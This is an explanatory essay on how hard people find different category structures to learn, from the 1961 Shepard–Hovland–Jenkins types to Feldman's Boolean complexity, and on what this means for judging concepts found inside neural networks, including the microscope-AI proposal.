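# How hard categories are for people to learn, and what that says about concepts learned by neural networks

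## Using human learning difficulty to judge a network's concepts

Category learning is the study of how people learn to sort things into groups. Since the 1950s, psychologists have taught invented categories to volunteers in the laboratory and recorded which ones people learn quickly, which take hundreds of attempts and which many people never learn. They have also tried to predict a category's difficulty from its structure alone.

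Psychological results on how hard categories are to learn may also be useful for studying artificial neural networks, the computer models behind current AI. A network adjusts large numbers of internal connections until it performs well on a set of examples, and in the process it forms its own groupings, only some of which match familiar human ideas. Anyone who hopes to learn something from a network therefore has to ask which of its groupings a person could learn. The psychological results offer a way to guess which ones before trying to teach them.

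### Cards, categories and rules

Eight cards are enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Each shows a square or a triangle, either white or black and either large or small. The properties that vary between cards, here shape, colour and size, are called *dimensions*. These are *binary* because each takes only two values.

*Categorization and Concepts*, a survey chapter by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, distinguishes a category, a set of things that go together, from a concept, the idea in somebody's mind that picks out the set. The *category structure* is the assignment of items to categories, with items described by their values on the dimensions rather than by their appearance. "White cards against black cards" and "squares against triangles" therefore share one structure, because in each a single dimension determines the category. Psychologists rely heavily on this abstraction. According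 to Goldstone and colleagues, at least 30 studies have used one particular structure of nine items on four binary dimensions, with materials ranging from geometric forms and cartoon faces to yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships. Invented items ensure that learners have no prior knowledge of the categories, and they let the experimenter make the dimensions about equally noticeable. But Goldstone and colleagues acknowledge that we can't assume in advance that everyday categories follow the same principles.

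A *rule* is a condition that settles membership. "White and square" is a rule, and it picks out two of the eight cards. A *prototype* is the average or most typical member of a category. Take the category of cards that have at least two of the values white, square and large. It has four members: the large white square, the large white triangle, the large black square and the small white square. No single value is common to all four, yet the large white square is the obvious centre of the group. Psychologists call this kind of structure a *family resemblance*, a phrase from Wittgenstein, who doubted that any definition could cover roulette, Frisbee and professional baseball while leaving out wars and debates. A learner could master the four-card category by accepting whatever looks close to the large white square, by memorising the members one at a time, or by working out the "at least two"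 rule. (Setting aside which dimension is which, there are just six ways to split eight such cards four against four, and these six types became the field's standard test.)

Some rules are much harder to learn than others. In 1956 Jerome Bruner and his colleagues gave people flash cards and had them work out a hidden rule by choosing cards and being told whether each one fitted. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho report in *Concepts and Categorization*, an earlier version of the survey chapter, that later research found "white and square" easier to learn than "if white then square", which was easier than "white if and only if square".

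On the eight cards, the "and" rule ("white and triangle") admits two cards, and the "if" rule ("if white then square") admits the other six. The "if and only if" rule admits four, the white squares and the black triangles. The "and" and "if" rules divide the deck into the same two groups and differ only in which group counts as the category, though the match is looser with more than two shapes in the deck. People still find the "if" rule harder. A measure of difficulty based only on how the deck divides would rate the two rules as equally hard.

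### A network feature as a category

A neural network passes each input through layers of simple units, and every unit produces a number, its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, read a unit by checking which inputs give it a high activation. Sometimes the inputs have an obvious theme. Often they do not: Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one unit that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A leading explanation is that networks represent more things than they have units, by spreading each thing over an overlapping combination of units. Researchers therefore look at *directions* as well, meaning weighted combinations of units. In what follows, a network *feature* is a unit or direction in a network's internal activity that responds to some set of inputs. Bereska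 and Gavves define the word more strictly, as a basic component of the representation that does not break down into simpler independent ones. (Psychologists also say "feature" for a value such as white or square, which is why the word "network" sometimes has to go in front.)

The set of inputs is what connects the two fields. Write *h(x)* for the list of activations that an input *x* produces in some layer, *c* for a direction and *t* for a cut-off. The feature then defines the category

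{ *x* : *h(x)* · *c* > *t* }

where the dot stands for the weighted sum. Every input above the cut-off is a member and every other input is not. Imagine a small network trained on the eight cards, with one unit that is active for white squares and black triangles and silent for the other four. Whatever job that unit does in the network, it sorts cards by "white if and only if square", and psychologists already know something about how people cope with that rule.

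Researchers can also start with a human category and look for a direction in the network that corresponds to it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes one way to do this, called concept activation vectors. The researcher collects examples and non-examples of a concept such as stripes, records the activations each produces in a chosen layer, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The researcher then treats the vector perpendicular to that boundary as the network's version of the concept. But the boundary may not be flat in the original dimensions, because earlier layers may have transformed them considerably. For example, no weighted sum of colour and shape can separate the cards in "white if and only if square" from the rest, yet a hidden layer can rearrange the cards so that a flat boundary separates them.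 Finding a direction for a category therefore does not show that people will find the category easy to learn.

Treating a feature as a set of inputs also loses information. Activation comes in degrees, and the researcher chooses the cut-off, although human categories have degrees too, since people reliably rate some birds as better examples of a bird than others. A list of members also doesn't show what they have in common. If the white cards in a deck happen to be exactly the square ones, a unit for white and a unit for square will pick out the same cards.

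The harder problem is that a category's members may have nothing in common that a person can perceive. Bereska and Gavves point to adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a network, as a hint that some features track patterns people can't perceive. People have no dimension on which to describe a category based on such a pattern, so psychological findings about learning difficulty can't be applied to it.

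### Microscope AI

How hard a network's concepts are for people to learn matters in practice for microscope AI, a proposal that Evan Hubinger described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a predictive model on data that they want to understand. During training, they use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's insides, to check that the model only predicts and does not search for ways to reach a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make better decisions. Because only people act, this approach avoids some of the dangers of building systems that pursue goals in the world.

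*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an earlier post about the interpretability researcher who championed microscope AI, explains the idea using Google Translate. The ordinary product is useful for its output, while a microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that the system holds implicitly.

Hubinger acknowledges that it is unclear whether prediction can be cleanly separated from goal-directed search, since a model that can predict the best action in a situation is presumably running a search to find it. His larger doubt is whether "enhanced human understanding alone" could replace the systems that people would otherwise build. He thinks it might where decisions are few and important, as in running a company or directing research, because keeping a human involved there adds little burden. He expects it to fall short for fine motor control or large numbers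 of small decisions. According to the post, Olah also thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive.

Both discussions assume that people can learn what a network knows. If nobody can learn a network's most valuable concept, even perfect transparency tools will display it without improving any decisions. According to the post on Olah's views, he guesses that networks' concepts become clearer as the networks improve to roughly human level, and that beyond that level they stay crisp but become "quite alien." Whether people could learn such concepts is disputed.

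Researchers have already learned new concepts by interpreting neural networks, though on a small scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several examples, including chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters, and previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict which proteins immune cells express. According to the paper, most scientists cannot use this method yet because it requires skill in machine learning and interpretability as well as knowledge of the subject.

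Specialists can recognise some concepts that are missing from written records. *Glyph* (2026) extracts concepts from clinical data and uses an automated procedure to interpret the ones linked to future disease. For a model of medical images, the procedure could broadly interpret 52.5% of these concepts with the help of the matching radiology reports. The researchers suspect that some of the others don't correspond to anything radiologists routinely write down. When radiologists looked at the images themselves, they recognised something in many of the concepts the procedure had failed to interpret.

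### Four things that absorbing a concept can mean

Suppose someone tries to learn the category picked out by a unit that is active for white squares and black triangles. At a minimum, she should be able to *sort new cases*, such as a white square of a size she has never seen. She might also be able to *state the rule*. She might be able to *reason with the concept*, so that if she is told a hidden card belongs to the category and is black, she concludes that it shows a triangle. And she might *remember it* for a month.

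People can learn to sort items into categories without being given a rule, and knowing a rule does not guarantee that they will sort by it. In a 1968 experiment that Goldstone and colleagues describe, Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on patterns of nine dots, each a distorted copy of a prototype that the learners never saw. Without being given a rule, the learners later classified the unseen prototypes better than new distortions. Even people who know a simple, clear-cut rule for a visual classification do better on items they have met often than on rare ones. Similarly, doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles an earlier case, even if the resemblance has no bearing on the diagnosis.

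Reasoning with a category makes different demands again. Someone who knows that an animal is a dog can guess about its legs, its diet and its probable owner. Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman found in 1998 that people who aim to make good inferences form different categories from people who aim to make coherent groups. Success at sorting is therefore weak evidence that somebody can think with a concept. Hubinger's proposal requires that ability because the knowledge has to guide decisions.

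The same survey reports that over time people tend to remember the gist of a category but forget its exact members. Someone who passed a test by memorising individual cards may remember little a few weeks later. A written rule can replace memory if the rule can be stated and the person can apply it.

### The standard learning trial

Most of the evidence on difficulty comes from experiments in which a learner sees an item, guesses its category, is told whether the guess was right, and moves on to the next item. The learner starts with no knowledge of the categories and learns them only from this feedback.

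Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, ran a recent version of the card experiment with 207 people, who had to call drawings of bugs "good" or "bad". The bugs varied in body pattern, antennae and wings, giving the same eight-item structure as the cards. One of these features alone gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. People completed five blocks of 48 trials and then classified every bug twice without feedback.

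The simplest measure of difficulty is errors, and their pattern can be as informative as their number. Learners who saw the bugs in mixed order averaged 44% accuracy on the two exceptions in the first block, below the 50% expected from guessing. Many had evidently already found the simple rule and were applying it to the exceptions. After 240 trials on eight bugs, fewer than half of this group answered in line with the full structure.

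Another measure is trials to criterion, the number of attempts a learner needs to reach a standard fixed beforehand. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), the standard was to reach and hold at least 80% correct, and only 40 of 91 participants managed it. The weakness of the measure is that people who never reach the standard have no score, and in this study those were the 51 who found the task hardest.

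Accuracy on new items comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by having a concept. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) tested 24 children aged five to seven on invented categories. The children saw six learning trials for each category, then picked out its members from 12 new items, half of which belonged. The bug experiment could not include such a test because its three binary dimensions yield only eight items and the learners had seen them all, so someone who had memorised the eight labels would have passed.

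### The yardstick as a testable claim

The central claim is that the structure of a machine concept, measured in advance, predicts how fast people will learn it. To test this, a researcher would choose several network features, collect the inputs on which each is active, and describe those inputs on dimensions that people can perceive. The researcher would then give each resulting structure a difficulty score and record the predicted order before volunteers learn the concepts through the standard trial. It would count against the claim if the volunteers' errors or trials to criterion did not follow the predicted order, or if a cruder measure, such as how alike the members look, predicted the order just as well.

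Difficulty scores can only rank concepts that people learn under the same teaching regime, because the order of examples affects how many people learn a category. In the experiment by Rubruck and colleagues, three groups were taught the same category, and every group saw each bug equally often. Yet 65.3% of people learned the full structure when the exceptions were introduced gradually, compared with 44.4% when the order was mixed and 19.4% when the exceptions came early and then became less frequent.

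One attempt to predict learning difficulty in advance has failed. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* used a sketch of a neural-network model to predict that a category would be harder to learn when a smaller proportion of its items' features varied with membership. The experiment compared four proportions and found no effect on the number of trials to criterion or on accuracy in the final block. The test of speed was weak because it included only the people who reached the criterion, about ten for each proportion, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The proportion of informative features is also only one measure of category structure, and psychologists have proposed others with a much longer record.

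## Learning the six Shepard–Hovland–Jenkins category types

The experiment with the longest record is one that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. They measured how hard it is for people to learn each of the six basic ways of dividing eight three-feature items into two groups of four. Psychologists have repeated the experiment many times since. According to *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis, 2013), most computational models of categorisation have to account for the order of difficulty found in this experiment before researchers will take them seriously. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network on the same six problems.

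### Why there are exactly six types

We can place the eight cards from the previous section at the corners of a cube so that moving along an edge changes one feature. Moving left to right changes the colour, front to back the shape, and bottom to top the size. A category of four cards is then a choice of four corners, and there are 70 such choices.

Many of the 70 splits have the same structure and differ only in which physical dimension plays which role (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996, *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*). Grouping the splits by structure leaves six types.

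The cube also shows why there can't be a seventh type. Categories can be sorted by how many edges join their four corners. With four edges, the corners form a face of the cube (Type I). Three edges either meet at one corner (Type IV) or run end to end without staying on one face (Type III). Two edges either share a corner, which leaves the fourth corner with no neighbour in its own category (Type V), or lie diagonally opposite each other (Type II). A category can't have exactly one edge, because the only two corners that are not next to either end of that edge are next to each other, which adds a second edge. With no edges, every neighbour of a member belongs to the other category (Type VI).

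| Type | Category A (the other four cards are category B) | Cards that the best one-feature rule gets right | Pairs within A that differ in one, two and three features | Share of the 70 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The white cards | 8 of 8 | 4, 2, 0 | 6 |
| II | White squares and black triangles | 4 of 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| III | The white cards, but with the large black triangle in place of the small white triangle (that is, white squares and large triangles) | 6 of 8 | 3, 2, 1 | 24 |
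| IV | The white cards, but with the large black square in place of the small white triangle (that is, at least two of white, square and large) | 6 of 8 | 3, 3, 0 | 8 |
| V | The white cards, but with the small black triangle in place of the small white triangle | 6 of 8 | 2, 3, 1 | 24 |
| VI | Cards with an odd number of the values white, square and large | 4 of 8 | 0, 6, 0 | 2 |

Type II uses an either-or rule on colour and shape, and size is irrelevant. Colour alone doesn't help, because half the white cards and half the black cards belong to category A, and the same is true of shape. In Types III, IV and V, a simple colour rule classifies six cards correctly and two incorrectly. Type IV is the family resemblance structure from the previous section.

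Type VI depends equally on all three dimensions, and changing any one feature of a card moves it to the other category. A learner can memorise the eight cards or use what Shepard and his colleagues called the odd-even rule. As Morgan and Johansen (2020) describe this rule in *Comparing methods of category learning*, the learner remembers one card and its category, then puts cards that differ from it in one or three features in the other category and cards that differ in two features in the same one.

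### The 1961 order and the 1994 replication

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used the standard learning trial, with figures that varied in colour, shape and size. When people first encountered each problem, they learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and Type VI slowest.

Someone who only memorised the items would have eight labels to learn in every type. Crump and colleagues note that the differences in difficulty therefore suggest that people look for some regularity in the categories.

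The position of Type II was the result that theories struggled with. At the time, many models assumed that learning spreads by similarity: a person who learns that one card is in category A becomes more inclined to put similar cards there too. A simple version of the idea is easy to work out. Suppose that the similarity between two cards shrinks by a factor *s*, somewhere between 0 and 1, for every feature in which they differ. If a category has *n*₁ pairs that differ in one feature, *n*₂ that differ in two and *n*₃ that differ in three, its total internal similarity is

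*n*₁*s* + *n*₂*s*² + *n*₃*s*³

With *s* at one half, the pair counts in the table give totals of 2.5 for Type I, 2.25 for Type IV, 2.125 for Type III, 1.875 for Type V, 1.75 for Type II and 1.5 for Type VI. The totals change with *s*, but their order does not. If similarity alone governed learning, Type II would be harder than every type except Type VI. Nosofsky and Palmeri report that a vast class of models wrongly predicted this about Type II.

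Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people also learn what to ignore. In Type II a learner can disregard size, which reduces the eight figures to four combinations of colour and shape. Types III, IV and V offer no such saving, because every dimension matters for at least some of the cards. (Later models that remember individual items and also learn where to direct attention reproduce the 1961 order.)

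Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the experiment with 120 people, enough to plot errors block by block. Each person was tested on two randomly chosen types, which gave 40 learners per type. Training ran in blocks of 16 trials, for at most 25 blocks (400 trials). The order of difficulty was the same as in 1961. As Crump and colleagues read the learning curves, the error rate had dropped below 10% by the fifteenth block for every type except Type VI. By then learners had seen each of the eight figures 30 times, so Type VI shows that a category's structure alone can make it hard to learn, even with a lot of practice.

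### The same six types with colours

The 1961 and 1994 experiments used *separable* dimensions, which people can easily attend to one at a time, as they can with shape and colour. Other dimensions, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour patch, are *integral*, meaning that people perceive them as a single whole and find it much harder to pick one out. If people learn Type II quickly by ignoring a dimension, the advantage should disappear when ignoring a dimension is difficult.

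Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this on 288 students, with 48 learning each type. The items were eight colours, each purple-blue or purple, dark or light, and dull or vivid. Each student trained until they had gone through all eight colours four times in a row without a mistake, or had reached 400 trials.

From fewest to most average errors, the types were I, IV, III, V, II and VI, the same order that the similarity sum gives. Students made significantly more errors on Type II than on Types III and IV, but the difference between Types II and V was not statistically reliable.

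The two hues were harder to tell apart in the dull colours than in the vivid ones. To check whether this could explain the poor results on Type II, Nosofsky and Palmeri looked separately at the students for whom hue, brightness or saturation was the irrelevant dimension. Type II results were worse than Type IV results in all three cases. The researchers also acknowledged that students learned every type more slowly than people had in the earlier experiments, so the difficulty of telling the items apart, as well as integrality, might have contributed to the reversal.

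Still, the students had to learn the same eight-item structures as the people in 1961, and Type II fell from second easiest to fifth. How the items divide into categories is therefore not enough to predict the order of difficulty, at least in the middle of the range. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, found something similar without relying on colours. The advantage of Type II over Type IV did not replicate when the items were harder to analyse into parts.

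### Online learners, instructions and names

Type II's place in the order of difficulty is also less certain with ordinary separable dimensions. Crump and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and gave each one of the six types to learn. The items were squares that varied in features such as border colour, fill colour and texture. Learners had up to 15 blocks of 16 trials.

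Online learners did about as well as laboratory learners on Type I, with errors falling below 10% by the second block. On the other types, their error rates levelled off near 20%, much higher than in the laboratory, and on almost every type they took nearly twice as many blocks as laboratory learners to reach the criterion of two perfect blocks in a row. Their error rates on Type II were close to those on Types III, IV and V, though they may have needed slightly fewer blocks to reach the criterion on Type II.

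Crump and colleagues first suspected that they were paying too little. In a follow-up with 82 people, limited to Types II and IV, one group received $0.75 and another received $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50 for accuracy. Higher pay attracted volunteers faster and reduced the share who quit from about 25% to 11%. But it did not significantly change the number of errors, and people still learned the two types at roughly the same rate.

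Some learners had reported believing that the rule changed from block to block. In a third experiment, with 200 people and Types I, II, IV and VI, participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start. The items were now simple geometric figures like those in the 1994 study. The learning curves for Types I and IV moved close to the laboratory results, but Types II and VI remained harder than in the laboratory. Everyone assigned Type I reached the criterion, compared with 73.1% for Type II, 56.4% for Type IV and 44.8% for Type VI.

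On that count Type II was clearly easier than Type IV, yet the two error curves were about the same. The table suggests a reason. A person who has not found the either-or rule of Type II has no simpler rule to use and may be right only half the time, while a person who has not mastered Type IV can get 75% by using one feature. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who reached the criterion made no errors, that everyone else on Type II guessed, and that everyone else on Type IV used a one-feature rule. The error rate would then be about 13% on Type II and about 11% on Type IV, even though more people had mastered Type II. Studies that report average errors can therefore disagree with studies that report how many people succeed about which type is easier. When Kurtz added more dimensions to his items, the either-or category regained its advantage in the likelihood of reaching a demanding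 criterion, but not in errors.

Some laboratory results agree with the online ones. Crump and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky in which people learned Types II and IV at about the same rate. They also describe a 2013 series of experiments by Kurtz and four colleagues, who argued that the Type II advantage depends on how much the instructions emphasise verbal rules. According to Morgan and Johansen, the series also found that how easily people can put a feature into words affects how well they learn Types II and IV, and can reverse their usual order.

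Other work supports both explanations. Moreton and Pertsova report that telling people to look for a rule encourages them to learn by forming explicit rules, as does giving them feedback on every trial. They also note that explicit learners tend to be either nearly perfect or near chance, the pattern assumed in the illustration above. In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan found that people learn categories more easily when the features are easy to name.

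Gerken, Quam and Goffman (2019), in *Adults Fail to Learn a Type of Linguistic Pattern*, report that adults who look at the items without any feedback find Type I easiest, then Type IV, then Type II. Moreton and Pertsova, in *Pastry phonotactics*, similarly found Type II harder than Types III and IV, both for sound patterns in made-up words and for visual items with the same structure. But they found the 1961 order in the sound patterns of natural languages.

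### Monkeys and infants

If people learn Type II by putting a rule into words, an animal without language should find it hard. J. David Smith, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, wanted to know whether language or consciousness lets humans categorise in ways that animals cannot, so he, John Paul Minda and David Washburn gave the six problems to humans and four rhesus monkeys. The monkeys answered with a joystick and completed more than 300,000 trials in total, according to the University at Buffalo's *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004).

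*Category learning in rhesus monkeys* (Smith, Minda and Washburn, 2004) reports that monkeys, like humans, did best when one dimension was relevant and worst when they had to memorise individual items. Unlike humans, the monkeys found either-or categories very difficult. As Gerken and colleagues summarise the results, the humans learned Type II, the either-or type, more easily than Type IV, while all four monkeys made more errors on Type II than on Type IV.

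Four animals are a small sample, although they averaged tens of thousands of trials each and all showed the same pattern. In *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman later taught both species either-or categories on items with three different numbers of dimensions. Both humans and monkeys kept making errors throughout, and the researchers concluded that both had substantial difficulty. The 2004 contrast between the species is therefore better understood as a difference in how well each learns a kind of category that is hard for both.

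Results from infants are evidence against the idea that people need words to learn a Type II category. Gerken and colleagues played four invented words, each repeated six times, to 18 infants aged about 11 months and to 42 college students. For some listeners, the two consonants in every word were either both voiced, as in "biza", or both voiceless, as in "pota". This is a Type II pattern because neither consonant alone shows whether a word fits. Other listeners heard words whose consonants shared a place of articulation. The infants learned both patterns and could tell new words that fit from those that did not. The students showed at best weak learning of one pattern. In a second experiment, students again failed to learn a Type II sound pattern but learned a Type IV pattern involving three sounds instead of two.

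Researchers recorded how long the infants listened to each word, whereas the students had to decide whether an "alien" or a "spy" had spoken it. This difference in method may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The infants learned without feedback or any words in which to state an either-or rule, so explicit verbal rules can't be the only way to learn a structure like Type II, though they may be how adults usually solve it with coloured shapes.

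### Predicting a missing feature

Morgan and Johansen compared the standard classification task with an inference task, using rocket ships whose wings, stripe and booster each came in two sizes. In classification, learners saw a complete ship and chose between the names "dreton" and "rilbar". In inference, they saw the name and two of the features and chose the third.

Only Types I, II, V and VI work with this second task. Suppose the missing feature is a card's colour. The question has a single right answer only if the white and black versions of every card are in different categories, so that the category name determines the colour. On the cube, this means that no edge within a category runs in the colour direction. In Types III and IV, the three edges within each category run in three different directions, so every dimension is ambiguous for some items.

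For the other four types, the inference task has the same logical form as the classification task, with the category name and one feature swapped. The two tasks would therefore be equally difficult under a measure based only on logical structure.

People did not find the inference and classification tasks equally hard. In the first experiment, 120 students each had 320 training trials, with 15 students for each combination of category type and task. Inference learners did better early on Type I, which Morgan and Johansen attribute to a habit of trying rules that use the category name. The same habit may have held them back on Type V, where about half of them stuck with a rule that used only the name and was right on 75% of trials. Significantly fewer classification learners stuck with a one-feature rule, even though an equally accurate one was available to them.

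These students also learned far less than people had in 1994. Classification was much worse on Types II, V and VI, and only two of the 15 inference learners on Type VI scored above 75% over the last four passes through the eight ships. Morgan and Johansen suspected that the wing widths and stripe lengths were awkward to describe in words. In a second experiment with 416 students, they replaced the features with a blue or green stripe, a pointed or rounded cone, and wide or narrow wings, and shortened the category names to one syllable.

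Accuracy improved significantly on Types I, II and VI, with a smaller and less certain gain on Type V. Classification learners did best on Type I and worst on Type VI, with no significant difference between Types II and V. Inference learners did better than classification learners on Type VI, and the gap between Types V and VI was only marginally significant. Many learners jumped quickly from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, as expected if they had suddenly found a rule. Of the people who mastered Type VI, 21% described something clearly consistent with the odd-even rule.

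After reviewing the replications, Morgan and Johansen judge that Type I is reliably the easiest and Type VI the hardest, with the others in between. The results from the students who learned colours, the monkeys and the online volunteers all fit this pattern. Types III, IV and V are similarly hard in most experiments, although they differed in the colour experiment. Wills et al. (2020) say that the advantage of Type I over Type IV replicates easily, but that the advantage of Type II over Type IV is "perhaps more elusive".

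We can be fairly confident that people will learn an unfamiliar category sooner if it depends on one feature than if it depends on the parity of three. To predict whether they will find an either-or category easier than a family resemblance category, we also need to know whether they can attend to the dimensions separately, whether they have names for the features, whether they get feedback, and what the instructions tell them to look for.

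## Measuring a concept's complexity by the length of its rule

Experiments on the six types rank only those six categories by difficulty. Predicting how hard people will find another category, such as one with four features or only three members, requires a score that can be calculated from the category itself. An obvious candidate is the length of the rule that describes the category. "White" is a shorter rule than "white and square, or black and triangle", and people learn it faster.

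In 1962, Neisser and Weene proposed that a category's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest description, as Goodwin and Johnson-Laird recount in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*. Psychologists soon moved on to other questions. In 2000, Jacob Feldman tested the proposal on far more categories than anyone had before, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*.

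### Counting literals

A rule's length is the number of *literals* it contains. A literal is one mention of a feature or its negation, so "white and not square" has two. The words "and", "or" and "not" aren't counted. Feldman defines the *Boolean complexity* of a category as the number of literals in the shortest formula that is true of all its members and of nothing else.

To find it, we can start by listing the members. The Type II category from the previous section contains the white squares and the black triangles, so the list is

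(white and square and large) or (white and square and small) or (black and triangle and large) or (black and triangle and small)

which has 12 literals. A list like this exists for every category, and for four cards with three features each it always has 12. The two white squares differ only in size, and since every card is either large or small, mentioning size adds nothing. We can cross it out and merge the two entries into "white and square". The same step merges the two triangle entries and leaves

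(white and square) or (black and triangle)

which has four literals. No shorter formula will do. Turning a black card white brings a square into the category but takes a triangle out of it, so the formula has to mention colour once in each direction, and the same goes for shape.

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods such as factoring out shared features. For Types I to VI, these methods gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly match the order of difficulty in the 1961 experiment. Earlier models needed several adjustable numbers to reproduce that order.

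### Forty-one kinds of amoeba

A fit to six data points is a weak test, so Feldman extended the set. He took every category structure with three or four binary features and two, three or four members, and grouped them into types in the same way as the original six. With three features, there are three types with two members, three with three members, and the original six with four. With four features, the counts are 4, 6 and 19. That makes 41 types in six families.

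He also varied which side of the split counted as the category, a factor he calls *parity*. The category was the smaller set in the "up" version and the larger set in the "down" version. The original six types divide the items equally and so have only one version, which leaves 76 concepts to learn.

Each of the 215 participants saw the concepts of a single family. The items were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number, and each concept was a new species. A screen showed every amoeba at once, with members of the species in the upper half and the rest in the lower half. People could study it for 10 to 20 seconds, based on five seconds for each amoeba in whichever group was smaller. Then the amoebas appeared one at a time in random order, and people pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species.

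Unlike in the standard learning trial, people did not learn by trial and error. The score reflects what they could take in and hold for a short time rather than how much practice they needed. The test also used only amoebas that they had just studied.

Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose, and people did better on the up versions by a roughly constant amount. Complexity and parity together explained about 50% of the variance in accuracy across the 76 concepts. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird put the share due to parity at almost 20%. When Feldman averaged the two parities and looked at each family separately, complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variance, though two of the families have only three types, and a straight line can easily fit three points well.

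Feldman described the result as an empirical "law" that difficulty is directly proportional to Boolean complexity. He acknowledged a good deal of unexplained variation, especially with four features and in the down versions, and attributed it to unknown processing factors and strategies. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the amoeba data did not exactly reproduce the 1961 order of the six types.

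### Why "and" is easier than "or"

Feldman used parity to explain why people learn "white and square" more easily than "white or square", although both rules have two literals. Researchers in the 1960s had repeatedly found this difference, and many took it as evidence that logical complexity has little to do with psychological difficulty.

"White and square" covers one of the four combinations of colour and shape, while "white or square" covers three. The two rules have the same structure and differ only in which side counts as the category, like the "and" and "if" rules compared earlier. According to Feldman, people find "and" easier than "or" and "if" because its category is the smaller side.

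Parity describes the cases in which people do better, but it doesn't fully explain why they do. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, suggests that people look for patterns in whichever set is easier to handle in working memory, normally the smaller one. Pertsova (2012), in *Linguistic categorization and complexity*, derives the advantage of "and" from a model learner that keeps no memory of earlier items. Her model also predicts that difficulty changes when each group has its own name instead of one being "not" the other. In an experiment with two named categories of unequal size, it isn't clear which should count as positive, so parity may have no definite value.

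### Shorter rules than Feldman's

The neat match with the 1961 order depended on a mistake. Write each item as three digits, one for each of the features *a*, *b* and *c*. Feldman's Type III has the members 000, 001, 010 and 101. Three of the four have *a* = 0, so he factored that out and was left with one exception:

*a* is 0 and not (*b* and *c* are both 1), or *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 and *c* is 1

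That has six literals. But we can pair the members differently. Items 000 and 010 share *a* = 0 and *c* = 0, and between them they cover both values of *b*. Items 001 and 101 share *b* = 0 and *c* = 1 and cover both values of *a*. So the category is also

not-*a* and not-*c*, or not-*b* and *c*

which has four literals. In terms of the cards, let the digit 0 stand for white, large and square, in that order. Feldman's formula then reads "white but not a small triangle, or a large black triangle", and the shorter one is simply "white squares and large triangles".

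The rule for Type IV, "at least two of white, square and large", can also be shortened, to "white and square, or large and (white or square)", which has five literals. Types V and VI stay at 6 and 10, so the corrected lengths for Types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Type II now has the same length as Type III, and Types III, IV and V, which people usually find about equally hard, now have three different lengths.

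Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, reached this conclusion using the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. He later found that the published length was not the shortest for nine of the 41 types. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give the same corrected lengths for the six types and say that the correct descriptions make much worse predictions.

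That criticism is fair for the six types, but it matters less over the larger set. Vigo compared the original and corrected rule lengths with people's accuracy on the 41 types in which positive examples did not outnumber negative ones. The original lengths explained 45% of the variance in accuracy, and his corrected lengths explained 42%. Longer rules are therefore still harder to learn on average, but rule length no longer explains the results for the six types, the most closely studied case.

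### What happens if "or else" is allowed

A second objection applies even when the formula lengths are correct. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to build formulas only from "and", "or" and "not". English also has "or else", which logicians call exclusive or. It is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

Suppose we accept "or else", meaning that exactly one of two conditions holds, as a basic operation that adds nothing to a rule's length. Type II then becomes "white or else triangle". White squares and black triangles qualify because each meets exactly one condition. White triangles meet both and black squares meet neither, so they are excluded. The rule has two literals instead of four.

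The rule for Type VI shrinks even more, from ten literals to three. Chaining the operation, as in "(white or else square) or else large", gives a rule that is true whenever an odd number of the three values is present, which is the definition of Type VI. The rule for Type V also drops to three literals, while those for Types III and IV stay the same length.

| Type | Shortest rule with "and", "or" and "not" | Literals | Shortest rule if "or else" is also free | Literals |
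|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | white | 1 | white | 1 |
| II | white and square, or black and triangle | 4 | white or else triangle | 2 |
| III | white and square, or large and triangle | 4 | (no shorter rule) | 4 |
| IV | white and square, or large and (white or square) | 5 | (no shorter rule) | 5 |
| V | white and not (small and triangle), or black and small and triangle | 6 | white or else (small and triangle) | 3 |
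| VI | white and (square and large, or triangle and small), or black and (square and small, or triangle and large) | 10 | (white or else square) or else large | 3 |

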